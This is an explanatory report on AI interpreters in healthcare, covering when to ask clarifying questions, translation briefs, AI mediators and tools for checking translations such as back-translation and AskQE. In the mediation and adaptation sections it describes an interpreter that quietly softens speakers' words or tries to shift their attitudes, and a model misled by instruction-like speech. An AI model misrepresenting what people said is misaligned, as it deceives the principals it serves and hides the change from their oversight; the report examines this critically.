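The system could also tell the doctor that the patient used a word meaning either dizzy or nauseated. This takes about as long as asking a question, but it lets the doctor decide whether the difference matters, which she can judge better than the system can. A note to the patient is less useful when the doctor's instruction is ambiguous, because the patient can't tell which meaning is right. In that case, the system should ask the doctor.

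Questions also become more burdensome as they accumulate. If the burden is 1 unit for the first question and 5 for the twentieth because everyone is losing patience, the threshold for asking about *mareada* rises from 2.5% to 12.5%. If a system asks about every trivial ambiguity early on, people may have little patience left when the conversation reaches the dose.

### Experiments with models that ask

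The rule for *mareada* is a simple application of the value of information, decision theorists' term for how much an answer is expected to improve the decision that follows. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models estimate this value before each question and ask only if it outweighed the burden of asking. In one test, a guessing game, the models asked yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10.

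The usual alternative is to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold. That rule ignores the stakes, so it treats a wrong guess about an animal the same as a wrong diagnosis. In an example that Dong and colleagues describe, their method kept asking about the disease for several rounds after the confidence rule had stopped. Across their experiments, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But it could ask too many questions when the penalty for each one was high. At the highest penalty they report for the guessing game, it scored −0.96, while a model that never asked scored 0.

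*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to planning household tasks, such as making breakfast for someone who wants non-dairy milk but hasn't said so. Given examples of other users' preferences, the method satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Asking at every opportunity scored about six percentage points lower than the new method.

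In a separate question-answering test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct wrong answers. Their method then asked fewer questions, because acting first and accepting a correction was often just as good. This works when the user can recognise a wrong answer. A doctor who hears "dizzy" has no reason to suspect an error, so an AI interpreter should decide when to ask on the assumption that nobody will correct it. An assistant designed for ordinary users may ask far too few questions when used as an interpreter.

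More computation does not necessarily help either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that standard reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, asked fewer clarifying questions at higher effort settings. The extra effort seemed to go into improving their answers to the question as they had interpreted it.

People don't reliably ask either. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models the choice between acting and asking in terms of expected regret, which is how much worse an action may turn out than the best one available. But in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people building with blocks rarely asked directly about ambiguous wording. One builder acted on an instruction to do "the same thing" without asking what it meant, then discovered that much of the work had to be mirrored. A language model given the same instruction asked in which plane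 to mirror the blocks. The builder found the mistake, but a misread sentence in a consultation leaves no evidence as visible as the blocks.

With speech, the system may also need to ask about words it never registered. In *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), a language model rated 141 clarification exchanges from a spoken dialogue system and judged 11.3% of them poor. The poor exchanges were concentrated in cases where the speech recogniser had dropped words. A system that detects a possible gap should ask the speaker to repeat the whole sentence, since it doesn't know enough to ask about a particular word.

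Most of these tests used simulated users, so the researchers had to assume how patient and honest users would be. None measured how repeated questions affect a real consultation.

### When the model is too sure

The rule depends on how accurately the model estimates its own chance of error. If the true chance that "dizzy" is wrong is 30% but the model estimates 2%, it calculates an expected harm of 0.8 units, which is less than the 1 unit of burden from asking, so it doesn't ask. Over a hundred such sentences, it would avoid 100 units of burden but cause 1,200 units of harm.

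If the true risk is 30%, the model makes the wrong choice only when it understates the risk more than twelvefold, but if the true risk is 4%, understating it by half is enough. So the rule tolerates a lot of overconfidence about obvious ambiguities but very little about subtle ones. Dong and colleagues found that their models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well when the models guessed animals, but less well when they diagnosed diseases.

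Bilingual reviewers can check the model's error estimates. If the estimates are accurate, reviewers should find about ten errors among 1,000 renderings that the model rated 1% likely to be wrong. If they find fifty, the system should treat a 1% estimate as 5%, and it will then ask about such sentences whenever a mistake would be more than 20 times as bad as asking a question.

That correction doesn't help when the model fails to generate the right meaning. In the question-answering test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had the model propose up to five intentions behind a request and compare them. A model limited to one regional sense of a word, like the Bolivian doctor who heard *intoxicado*, will propose only that meaning, so nothing will trigger a question. Hospitals should therefore add a fixed list of things the system must always confirm, however high its confidence, including doses, allergies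 and words with known regional differences.

### Whose costs count

So far the rule has used the total harm to the two principals, but they rarely share it equally. Suppose that 38 of the 40 units of harm from misreading *mareada* fall on the patient and 2 on the doctor. Asking the question does 0.8 units of harm to the doctor, because she is running late, and 0.2 to the patient.

| Costs the system counts | Wrong reading | Asking | Threshold | Decision at 30% |
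|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's only | 2 | 0.8 | 40% | Don't ask |
| Patient's only | 38 | 0.2 | 0.5% | Ask |
| Both | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | Ask |

A hospital can end up using the doctor's figures without meaning to. Doctors notice interruptions and complain about them, but patients seldom discover that the system misread them. If the vendor adjusts the system in response to complaints, the system will gradually ask fewer questions.

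The Spanish word *aborto* can mean a miscarriage or an induced abortion. If a patient uses it while her mother-in-law is in the room, asking which she meant could harm her far more than a temporary misunderstanding would. Explaining the ambiguity aloud would be no better. The system can ask to continue in private, but this requires a standing rule that it never clarifies certain topics in front of relatives.

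Adding up the parties' losses doesn't work when they are opponents. If misreading an injured man's statement leaves him 40 units worse off and his insurer 40 better off, the total is zero and the system would never ask what he meant. In such cases it should keep the ambiguity where the other language allows, or point it out to both sides, and let them decide whether to resolve it.

### What a fuller brief changes

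The instructions and context an AI interpreter receives, called its translation brief, also affect how it translates ordinary sentences that raise no question. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) tested seven general language models and three dedicated translation systems, including Google Translate, as interpreters in 5,624 scenarios built from film and television subtitles. The scenarios covered all twelve directions between Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean.

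A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each scenario, averaging about 16, and later judged whether each translation met them. The questions covered three layers:

- **Semantic:** does the translation preserve the facts, names and quantities?
- **Pragmatic:** does it still work as the request, apology or complaint that the speaker intended?
- **Cultural and social:** does it suit the speakers' relationship, for example by using the right level of politeness?

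Every interpreter did best on the semantic layer and worst on the cultural and social one. Averaged over the ten systems and the kinds of question, pass rates in Korean were 83.2% on the semantic layer, 55.6% on the cultural and social layer, and 66.8% on the remaining layer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, at about 90%, and the smallest language model, Tiny Aya, scored 44%.

Haznitrama and Oh then tried four briefs on the seven language models, using about 1,090 difficult scenarios.

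| Brief | All seven models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate literally and add nothing | 36.4% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| The same, with the context of the conversation | 40.3% | 44.9% | 46.2% |
| Translate for a stated purpose, audience and tone | 49.0% | 64.1% | 55.1% |
| Adapt freely and explain what is implied, with notes on both cultures | 51.3% | 75.2% | 45.9% |

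Context alone added only about four points of the rise from 36.4% to 51.3%. Much of the remaining gain came from lifting the bare brief's ban on adapting tone or adding clarifications, because the checklists rewarded appropriate tone. The researchers had also used their notes on the cultures to write the checklists, so the fullest brief gave the model some of the material the checklists were based on.

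Flash Lite and one other model did worse with the fullest brief than with the shorter one before it, so a hospital should test its brief on the model it will use. Flash Lite's figures are less reliable because the hard scenarios came partly from its own failures.

The researchers also compared their scores with four automatic measures of translation quality. These measures could distinguish a weak system from a strong one but were poor at identifying a strong system's failures. Among the quarter of Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations that each measure rated highest, 10–12% met no more than 60% of the checklist. Among the quarter that each rated lowest, 62–70% met at least 90%. One example was Google Translate's Korean translation of an Indonesian remark about not being able to change the past. A standard measure gave the translation 0.895, among its highest scores, but the translation met only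 2 of 23 criteria because it was too cold for the situation.

It is less certain whether the checklist deserves more trust than those measures. Haznitrama and Oh couldn't find people fluent in both languages for all twelve directions, so their human raters knew only the language of the translation. The raters agreed with the model judge 75% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. Their answers suggest that the judge was up to 19 points too strict in three of the four languages. The judge caught 81% of the errors that the researchers planted in translations.

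The listeners were also language models. They sometimes refused to play their parts, in up to 12.6% of replies in Bengali, though excluding those replies changed the scores by less than a point. The larger limitation is that a simulated listener has nothing at stake. It can reply sensibly to a mistranslated instruction, but the simulation doesn't show what a patient would have done at home.

The weighting is unsuitable for a hospital. Only 18% of the questions concerned literal meaning, so a typical translation could fail all of them and still score 82%. A clinical version should score meaning separately, so that high marks for politeness can't offset a mistranslated dose.

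The study also tested six-turn conversations. Three language-model setups passed 92–94% of the checks on individual turns, and somewhat fewer of the checks on whether the whole conversation was consistent and achieved its purpose. Those rates are much higher than the single-turn results, mostly because the researchers generated the checklists differently. In a small follow-up on the same opening turns, the multi-turn procedure gave scores more than 20 points higher than the single-turn procedure. The comparisons between systems are therefore more useful than any percentage alone.

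### AI that mediates

Some developers want an AI intermediary to notice conflict and help resolve it, as well as translate well. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) studied 164 disputes over a basketball jersey bought online. In each, a person played the seller and a language model played the buyer. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, untrained people mediated 50, and the other 59 had no mediator.

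Sellers expressed less negative emotion after the AI's messages, from an average of 0.24 before to 0.18 after on a scale from 0 to 1. Human mediators had no significant effect. The AI also proposed a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for human mediators. But someone walked away from 47% of the AI's disputes, compared with 58% with human mediators and 54% with no mediator, and those differences could easily be due to chance. A language model scored the emotions, and its scores matched human ratings moderately for anger and hardly at all for fear.

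In *PROMEDIATE*, Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) simulated negotiations among several parties. In the hardest setting, a mediator designed to address social and emotional problems raised a measure of consensus by 10.65 percentage points, compared with 7.01 for a generic one. However, consensus is a questionable goal for an interpreter, because a patient who stops objecting to an operation may have had good reasons to object.

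Knowing when to step in is even harder. In *CC-MEDIATION*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 1,661 dialogues about cultural disagreements, such as one in which people from Cyprus and Singapore have different ideas of a good neighbour. Six models had to pick the turn at which a mediator should intervene. They were right 11.3% to 35.8% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing among the six possible turns. Asking them to reason step by step lowered their accuracy.

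Training on similar dialogues raised three open models' accuracy above 91%. But the researchers created each conflict by inserting an instruction at a chosen turn, so the trained models may have learned to recognise this scripted change, whereas real disagreements often build gradually. The original six models were also fairly old, and newer ones may do better.

The mediator in that study succeeds if it makes one speaker more accepting of cultural differences. The aim may be worthy, but neither speaker asked for it. An interpreter with the same aim would be trying to change the attitudes of the people it is supposed to represent.

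In Hale and Gratch's experiment, everyone could read the mediator's messages and knew who had sent them, and the seller could reject a proposal. If an interpreter calmed a dispute by softening each side's words, neither side would know there was a change to reject.

### How far to let it adapt

Some adaptation is unavoidable. Korean verb endings mark the speaker's level of politeness, so a system translating an English-speaking doctor's "sit down" has to choose a level she never specified. Even a word-for-word translation may misrepresent her by making her sound rude. The results from Haznitrama and Oh support giving the system enough context to make such choices well, even if the benefit is smaller than reported.

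An intermediary may also have reason to adapt content, because listeners may need to know something the speaker takes for granted, as with the patient's fast. Sperber and colleagues note that human interpreters make such implied meaning explicit.

The case against is that tone carries information, as it did when the Hmong patients described their pain. If the system turns "I can't stand this any longer" into "I am in some discomfort", the doctor can't know that the original complaint was more urgent. Training on listeners' ratings could encourage this, since people may prefer pleasant translations.

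Softening is also harder to notice in a machine. Doctors who work with several human interpreters may notice that one interpreter's patients seem unusually calm. But if an AI system's brief encourages softening, it affects every patient who uses the system, so doctors have little to compare those patients with.

A reasonable test is whether the listener might act differently if he knew exactly what the speaker had said. A polite Korean verb ending usually makes no such difference, so the system can choose it without comment. But one seller in Hale and Gratch's study wrote "NO REFUND ALL SALES ARE FINAL PERIOD". If an interpreter rendered this as "I'm afraid I can't offer a refund", the buyer might keep bargaining with someone who was about to walk away. The system should keep the bluntness or, if the other language can't express it naturally, add a note that the seller is angry.

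The system should tell both sides when it adds an explanation. Haznitrama and Oh's fullest brief has the model put clarifications in brackets, but that isn't transparent enough. The listener may think the speaker wrote the bracketed text, and the speaker never learns that it was added.

### What the AI companies' rules imply

An AI interpreter built on a general model also inherits the rules its developer trained into it. For Anthropic's Claude models, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026) names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products with the model, and the end users. In a hospital, the operator might be the hospital or a software vendor, and the doctor holding the phone is clearly a user. The patient's position depends on how the operator describes the arrangement. The operator should therefore state that the system works for both people equally,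 since an assistant that treats the doctor as its only user might take her side whenever their interests differ.

Under the constitution, ethics, including honesty, generally takes priority over helpfulness. That should count against a doctor's request to make a risky operation sound safer in translation than in English.

Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they say clear rules make most sense when errors are severe enough that predictability matters, or when individual judgement may not be reliable enough. Both conditions apply to an interpreter whose output nobody in the room can check. So a fixed list of details to confirm and situations that require a human fits their reasoning, even for a model that otherwise relies on judgement.

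In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) sets out a chain of command under which models follow developers' and users' instructions, with exceptions for certain kinds of harm. It also warns that a model may misunderstand its task or be misled by a third party. An AI interpreter faces an unusual form of this problem because its job is to translate almost everything it hears, including sentences that sound like instructions.

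Suppose a patient tells the system, "Don't tell the doctor, but I stopped taking the pills." As with a human interpreter, leaving the remark untranslated may be dangerous, but translating it reveals what she thought she was saying in confidence. The operator can prevent many such cases by having the system announce at the start, in both languages, that it will translate everything either person says, including anything addressed to the system.

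## Checking a translation in a language you cannot read

A doctor who uses software to translate her instructions into a language she can't read can try to check the result with one of several tools that give her something in English to judge. Researchers assess these tools by whether they lead users to accept translations that are good enough and reject those that aren't, which is called appropriate reliance. The tools need no reply from the patient and no second expert, so the doctor can use them before the patient sees anything. They suit written messages better than conversation, where inspecting every sentence would take too long.

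### Five checks

Suppose the doctor writes, "Take one pill twice a day, and stop if you get a rash," and the Spanish version tells the patient to take one pill twice a week.

Many clinicians already use back-translation. The doctor translates the Spanish back into English, usually with the same software, and compares the result with what she wrote. If it reads "Take one pill twice a week", she can see the mistake.

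Quality estimation uses a model to predict how good a translation is, without a human translation for comparison. Developers train the model on translations that people have scored. The model processes the English and Spanish together and produces a number, which the software may turn into a label such as "good". The doctor cannot tell from the number or label what is wrong with the translation, and one wrong word may barely lower the score of an otherwise accurate sentence.

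Error highlights come from a similar model that marks suspect words and grades each one as minor, major or critical. But the marks are on the Spanish text, so the doctor would see *semana* in red and have to find out that it means "week".

She can also ask a language model to compare the two versions and explain in English any errors it finds, though she then has to trust its explanations.

The fifth check, AskQE, breaks the comparison into questions. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *ASKQE*, describe how it works:

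1. A language model lists the separate facts in the English sentence, and a second model discards any that the sentence doesn't support.
2. A language model writes questions that the English answers, such as "How often should the patient take the pill?" and "When should the patient stop?"
3. Google Translate turns the Spanish back into English.
4. The language model answers each question twice, once from the original English and once from the back-translation.
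5. The software averages the similarity of the paired answers into a score, or shows the doctor the answers side by side.

Here the doctor would see "twice a day" next to "twice a week". If the Spanish had left out the rash, the second answer about when to stop would be missing or wrong. The questions direct her to details she might skim over in a back-translation. But the method can't expose an error that no question covers, and it is weak at catching changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small".

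AskQE also relies on back-translation in its third step. Ki and colleagues expected good software to hide few errors when translating the text back. At worst, they thought, it would add new errors and make the check too cautious.

Back-translation and AskQE help only the person who wrote the original, so the doctor can't use them on the patient's answers. The system could show the patient a back-translation in her own language, but then she would have to check it herself.

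### How back-translation misleads

To produce a back-translation, the software translates the text into the other language and then back again. If the result contains an error, the doctor can't tell which translation introduced it. Even if it contains none, the first translation may have had a mistake that the second one undid.

Researchers in Arizona found both problems in 2016, when they used Google Translate to put 100 sets of clinicians' instructions into Spanish and back. One set recommended eyelid scrubs for inflamed eyelids. The software translated "scrubs" in the sense of bushes, as *matorrales* (thickets), then translated that back to "scrubs", so the English looked fine. Another set told the patient to take Trental, a circulation drug, and vitamin E three times a day. The Spanish was correct, but the back-translation read "Take vitamin E trental and three times a day".

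Bilingual reviewers judged the safety of both versions of each set.

| | Back-translation looked safe | Back-translation looked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish was safe | 89 | 2 |
| Spanish was unsafe | 6 | 3 |

A doctor who relied on the back-translations would have caught three of the nine unsafe translations. One of the six she would have missed was an instruction with separate doses for ibuprofen and acetaminophen. The Spanish named both drugs and then listed both doses, so the patient had to guess which dose belonged to which drug. The back-translation put each dose next to its drug again. Google Translate has changed a lot since 2016, but any software that makes sense of garbled text can hide errors this way.

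The risk is greater when a model has learned what the text usually says. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, trained a small language model to translate farm-machinery manuals into English, using ten manuals from one manufacturer. The test used two more of the manufacturer's manuals, with errors planted in their translations. These errors included changing a number or a unit, removing a "not" or a condition, swapping a word for its opposite, and weakening an obligation, such as by turning "must" into "should".

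Before training, the model's back-translations revealed many of these errors. After training, they hid many of them, especially the weakened obligations, even though the model's scores for translation quality had risen. This is probably because manufacturers reuse text. In the two test manuals, 69% and 42% of the passages also appeared word for word in the training manuals. A model trained repeatedly on a sentence with "must" may write "must" even if the translation it is given has "should". Hospitals also reuse standard sentences, so a hospital that trained a back-translation model on its own leaflets could make its checks less safe while every quality score improved.

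Researchers disagree about how much a good round trip proves. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that scores language models on round trips, acknowledges that errors in the two directions may cancel out. It also cites recent work in which round-trip scores agreed strongly with people's preferences among leading models. Both can be true, because in research that Oksanen reviews, round-trip scores based on meaning matched human ratings well for whole systems but poorly for single sentences. The scores may therefore help a hospital choose between two products, but they are less useful to a doctor deciding whether to trust one sentence.

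Back-translation scores also depend on the kind of text. In *IndicDBBench* (2026), a test of database questions in Indian languages, they reflected how predictable the text was more than how well the software had translated it. Human translators lost marks when their correct wording came back into English slightly different from the original. Text that the software had left in English came back perfectly, although a reader who knew no English could not have understood it.

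### An experiment with physicians

Doctors may make better decisions with an imperfect check than with none. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*. They used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions into Chinese. Three bilingual physicians agreed on how much harm each translation could do.

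The researchers then recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. For each sentence, the physicians first decided without help whether to give the translation to a patient, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then judged the same sentences again, this time with help: 35 physicians saw back-translations, and the other 30 saw labels from a quality-estimation model.

The main measure combined accuracy with confidence, on a scale from −100 for a physician who was always wrong and fully confident to 100 for one who was always right and fully confident. Quality estimation raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

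The results for dangerous translations went the other way. These are some of the sentences the researchers list, with the percentage of physicians who decided correctly:

| Sentence | Potential harm | With back-translation | With quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two antibiotics, with doses and durations | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
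| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The quality-estimation labels explain much of this. Bilingual physicians judged that nine of the 28 translations could cause moderate or worse harm. The model labelled two of the nine as consistent with the original and five more as retaining most of its meaning, which a translation can do even if it omits the dose. Both translations in the "high" category were among those five.

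The labels also depended on very small differences in score. On a scale from −1 to 1, anything above 0.101 counted as consistent and anything below 0.072 as missing significant parts. The researchers had set these cut-offs using one bilingual physician's judgements of 125 sentences.

Back-translation helped physicians reject bad translations, while quality estimation helped them accept good ones. The overall score weights every sentence equally, so withholding a harmless translation lowers it as much as handing over a life-threatening one. The results on dangerous sentences matter more for patient safety, but withholding a good translation also does harm if the patient goes home with nothing she can read.

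The physicians preferred quality estimation, even though back-translation was better at catching dangerous errors. When asked how confident they would be using their system at work, those with quality estimation averaged 2.6 out of 5 and those with back-translation averaged 1.6. A back-translation full of odd phrases looks less reliable than a label that seems to give a clear answer.

The experiment used only 28 sentences and one language, so it can't show exactly how much either tool helps. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two, but didn't test this.

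### Four kinds of feedback compared

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) compared back-translation with three newer kinds of feedback. The researchers asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine passing on official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each participant saw 20 translations and decided whether each was safe to share or needed a bilingual person's review, first without feedback and then with one kind of feedback. Five bilingual reviewers judged half of the translations safe.

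| Feedback | Correct alone | Correct with feedback | Safe translations accepted, with feedback | Unsafe translations rejected, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Model-written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question table from AskQE | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

People who used the question table made the most correct decisions, but they had also done best without help. Back-translation improved accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and the question table by 10.6. The difference in final accuracy between those two groups could be due to chance. The evidence that question tables beat highlights and explanations is stronger. The improvement with highlights was too small to rule out chance, and participants complained that the marks were on Spanish words they couldn't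 read.

Participants were better at recognizing good translations than bad ones. Without feedback, they accepted 73% of the safe translations but rejected only 51% of the unsafe ones, which is no better than chance. Even with the question table, they accepted 31% of the unsafe translations.

Ki and colleagues warn that explanations and highlights lead people to over-rely on AI, because more participants switched from a right decision to a wrong one after seeing them. The detailed counts for explanations are less alarming, since 31 of the 48 such switches, out of 360 decisions, were rejections of safe translations. In the other 17, participants switched to accepting an unsafe translation, compared with 16 in the back-translation group and 12 with the question table. Participants caught unsafe translations about as well with explanations as with the question table, and the main drawback of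 explanations was that people rejected more safe translations.

Back-translation had different effects in the two experiments. It made physicians better at rejecting bad Chinese translations but did little for their decisions overall. For people checking Spanish, it improved decisions overall but left them better at accepting good translations than rejecting bad ones. Google Translate may produce cleaner English from Spanish than from Chinese, which would give readers less reason for suspicion. The errors also differed, because the Chinese ones came from real machine translation, while a language model had planted most of the Spanish ones in good human translations. Nobody has tested both languages with the same people and the same kinds of error.

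The Spanish task was also easier than real work in one respect. The researchers started with 40 translations, on which the bilingual reviewers agreed only moderately, and kept the 20 with the most agreement. This probably removed the translations that are hardest for people who aren't bilingual to judge.

### Why people accept translations they can't judge

People who accept a bad translation don't necessarily believe it is correct. In the museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, 452 visitors used English translations of Spanish messages to work out where a fictional visitor had been. One message said she had stepped on letters and signs from many languages, a reference to a floor covered in writing. The translation began "Write letters and signs", which suited a wall of sticky notes instead.

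Visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong place much more often when the translation was misleading, but their confidence didn't change significantly with the type of error. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these people relied on bad translations because they had no way to evaluate them and nothing else to go on. A general warning that machine translation makes mistakes would therefore do little for them unless it came with something they could do about those mistakes.

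The visitors learned after each choice whether they had been right. Those who had lost points because of a misleading translation were more likely to say they compared the English with the Spanish, but this didn't help people who knew little Spanish. A doctor who gives a patient a translated leaflet usually gets no such feedback.

Visitors who knew some Spanish noticed awkward wording but not errors of meaning. They may be at greater risk than people who know no Spanish if they count a sentence as checked because it sounds right.

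A check can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In research that Oksanen cites, 52 people used back-translation to help them write messages in a language they didn't know. It made them more confident in their translations but didn't improve the translations.

Even with a good back-translation, the doctor still has to compare two texts, and people do this badly when the text is difficult. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 306 people rate AI translations while viewing the original. Some translations put readability first, and the researchers had revised others to keep more of the original. People rated the more faithful versions higher for simple stories, but rated the two kinds similarly for literary and philosophical prose.

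Many discharge instructions are dense. In the Arizona test, instructions written at a higher reading level were more likely to become unsafe in Spanish. Those that mentioned a medicine had about five times the odds of becoming unsafe, though this estimate is very rough because so few translations were unsafe. The texts that most need checking may therefore be the hardest to check. A single overall rating also gives people no reason to look for particular losses, so a doctor would probably do better to check the dose, timing and warnings separately.

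### Automatic detection of critical errors

Software could compare the two texts instead. In critical-error detection, a model reads the original and the translation and decides whether the translation changes the meaning seriously enough to cause harm if the recipient acts on it.

Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, tested a range of models on English sentences translated into German. They used three datasets, two of them from WMT, an annual machine translation conference. Scores are correlations, where 1 means perfect detection and 0 means no better than guessing.

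| Collection | Share with errors | GPT-4o with brief instructions | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT-21 | 30% | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| WMT-22 | 5.5% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| SynCED-EnDe 2025 | 50% | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The third collection is partly synthetic, and its creators selected examples with clear answers, which may be why detection looks nearly solved there. WMT-21 contains subtler changes of meaning. The best model there scored 0.51. Judging from its published results, it missed about a third of the errors, and about a third of its alerts were false. The best entry in the original 2021 competition scored 0.55 for the same language pair, according to Oksanen, though probably on different sentences. The models Chopra and colleagues tested are now old, and current ones may do better.

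The model that scored 0.92 on WMT-22 was trained on about 170,000 labelled translations, more than 155,000 of them from WMT-22. No hospital has a comparable number of labelled translations for Somali or Burmese, the languages for which it most needs a detector.

Some of the instructions also told the models to report no error when they were uncertain. That suits a company that wants few interruptions, but a hospital would want the models to report any possible error in a dose or allergy, and it would have to accept more false alarms.

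Hospitals may prefer a detector that runs on their own computers, so that patients' records stay in the building. *How Small Can You Go?* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested models small enough to run on a laptop. The best model scored 0.88 on the curated collection but 0.39 on WMT-21. The smallest models tended to miss wrong names and numbers, which in a hospital could mean the wrong drug or dose.

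Oksanen also trained a direct checker, which read the farm manuals' English text and its translation together. It caught most of the planted errors, including many that the trained back-translator concealed, but it did poorly on units and on kinds of number change it hadn't seen in training. A simple rule that compared numbers and units caught those, though it also flagged harmless rewrites. When the checker examined real Finnish translations with no planted errors, most of its alerts were false because it reacted to normal differences between Finnish and English.

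AskQE also separates mild errors from serious ones less well when the errors are natural than when they are planted. Its similarity score averaged 0.815 for planted spelling mistakes and 0.496 for planted changes of meaning. On natural errors in biomedical texts, it averaged 0.736 for translations in the mildest category and 0.688 for those with critical errors. With a gap that small, the score for a single sentence is little help in judging whether its translation is dangerous.

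### When harmful errors are rare

Most sentences in a usable translation are fine, and this makes even a good check produce many false alarms. Suppose a hospital translates 1,000 sentences and 50 of them are harmful. A check catches 80% of the harmful sentences and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. (These figures are invented.)

- It flags 40 of the 50 harmful sentences and misses 10.
- It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones.
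- That makes 135 flags, of which 40, or 30%, are right.

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common harmful sentences are. The table shows results for the same check at different rates of harmful sentences. The Spanish and Chinese rows use the rates Khoong and colleagues found in discharge instructions.

| Harmful sentences in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
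|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, as in Spanish | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| 80, as in Chinese | 64 | 16 | 92 | 41% |
| 500, as in many experiments | 400 | 100 | 50 | 89% |

A check that works well in an experiment where half the translations are bad can therefore be exhausting in use. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sentences are harmful. If people with the question table behaved as they did in the sharing experiment, they would reject 34 of the harmful sentences and 144 of the harmless ones. They might behave differently, since people who rarely meet an error may stop looking for one.

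The same thing happened with real data from WMT-22, where about one translation in eighteen was bad. Judging from the scores Chopra and colleagues published, GPT-4o with brief instructions caught at least 95% of the bad translations, but about two-thirds of its alerts were false.

Overall accuracy is also misleading when errors are rare. In a simulation with the biomedical texts, Ki and colleagues used AskQE to decide which translations to accept, and 75.75% of its decisions matched those based on human reviewers' ratings. The best of the other automatic measures reached 68.85%. But a cruder rule, which rejected a translation only if more than five pairs of answers differed, reached 74.19%. AskQE asks about 3.4 questions per passage, so that rule can seldom have rejected anything, and accepting almost every translation would apparently have done nearly as well as AskQE.

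Reducing false alarms saves reviewers time, and catching more errors helps patients. In the first example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% would raise the share of flags that are correct from 30% to 68%. Catching every harmful sentence would raise that share only to 34%, but no harmful sentence would reach a patient unflagged.

A whole leaflet is more likely than a single sentence to contain a harmful error or trigger a false alarm. This example uses the figures from the first one and assumes that a leaflet has six sentences, about the average in the study by Khoong and colleagues, and that errors and false alarms fall at random. Without checking, 27% of leaflets would contain a harmful sentence. Among leaflets with no flags, about 7% still would. But nearly half of the harmless leaflets would have at least one flag, so a doctor who withheld every flagged leaflet would leave many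 patients without one.

### Using the checks to direct a reviewer

A hospital can instead send only the flagged sentences to a bilingual reviewer. In the first example, the reviewer would read 135 sentences instead of 1,000 and find 40 of the 50 harmful ones.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) reports a test of back-translation on English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The researchers translated 3,000 passages back into Pali and ranked them by how much of the original wording had disappeared. Reviewing the worst-ranked 20% would have found 67.1% of the major errors, and 23.2% of the passages reviewed would have contained a major error. The researchers deliberately included many risky passages, so the method would probably find fewer errors per hour in ordinary text.

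A score that didn't use back-translation found 147 major errors in the 20% it rated riskiest, compared with 139 for back-translation, but 128 of the errors were common to both. A second check may therefore find fewer new errors than its separate results suggest.

Checks are more useful together if they fail for different reasons. Back-translating with a different company's software makes the same error less likely in both directions, though another system could still turn *matorrales* into "scrubs". A rule that compares numbers and units doesn't rely on a model to interpret the sentence, so its result doesn't depend on how fluent the back-translation is. In the farm manuals, such a rule caught the changes that the trained checker tended to miss.

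The bilingual reviewer should also read some sentences that no check has flagged. These should include all doses, allergies and warnings about when to return to hospital, plus a random sample of the remaining sentences. Reviewing only flagged sentences would show the hospital how many flags were false, but it needs the random sample to estimate how many harmful errors the checks are missing.

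## Catching errors during the conversation and in later review

In a spoken consultation, the doctor and patient can look for signs of errors as they talk, and the hospital can have bilingual people review recordings afterwards.

### Asking the patient to explain

*Teach-back*, a systematic review of asking patients to explain the plan in their own words, found that 95% of the included studies reported benefits. Most of these studies measured learning immediately afterwards, and the review covered patient education in general. It is good evidence that teach-back helps people learn what they were told, but it doesn't show how well teach-back detects interpreting errors.

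Because the patient's answer comes back through the same interpreter, a second error can hide the first. Suppose a doctor tells a Spanish-speaking patient to take one pill twice a day and to stop if she feels dizzy or gets a rash.

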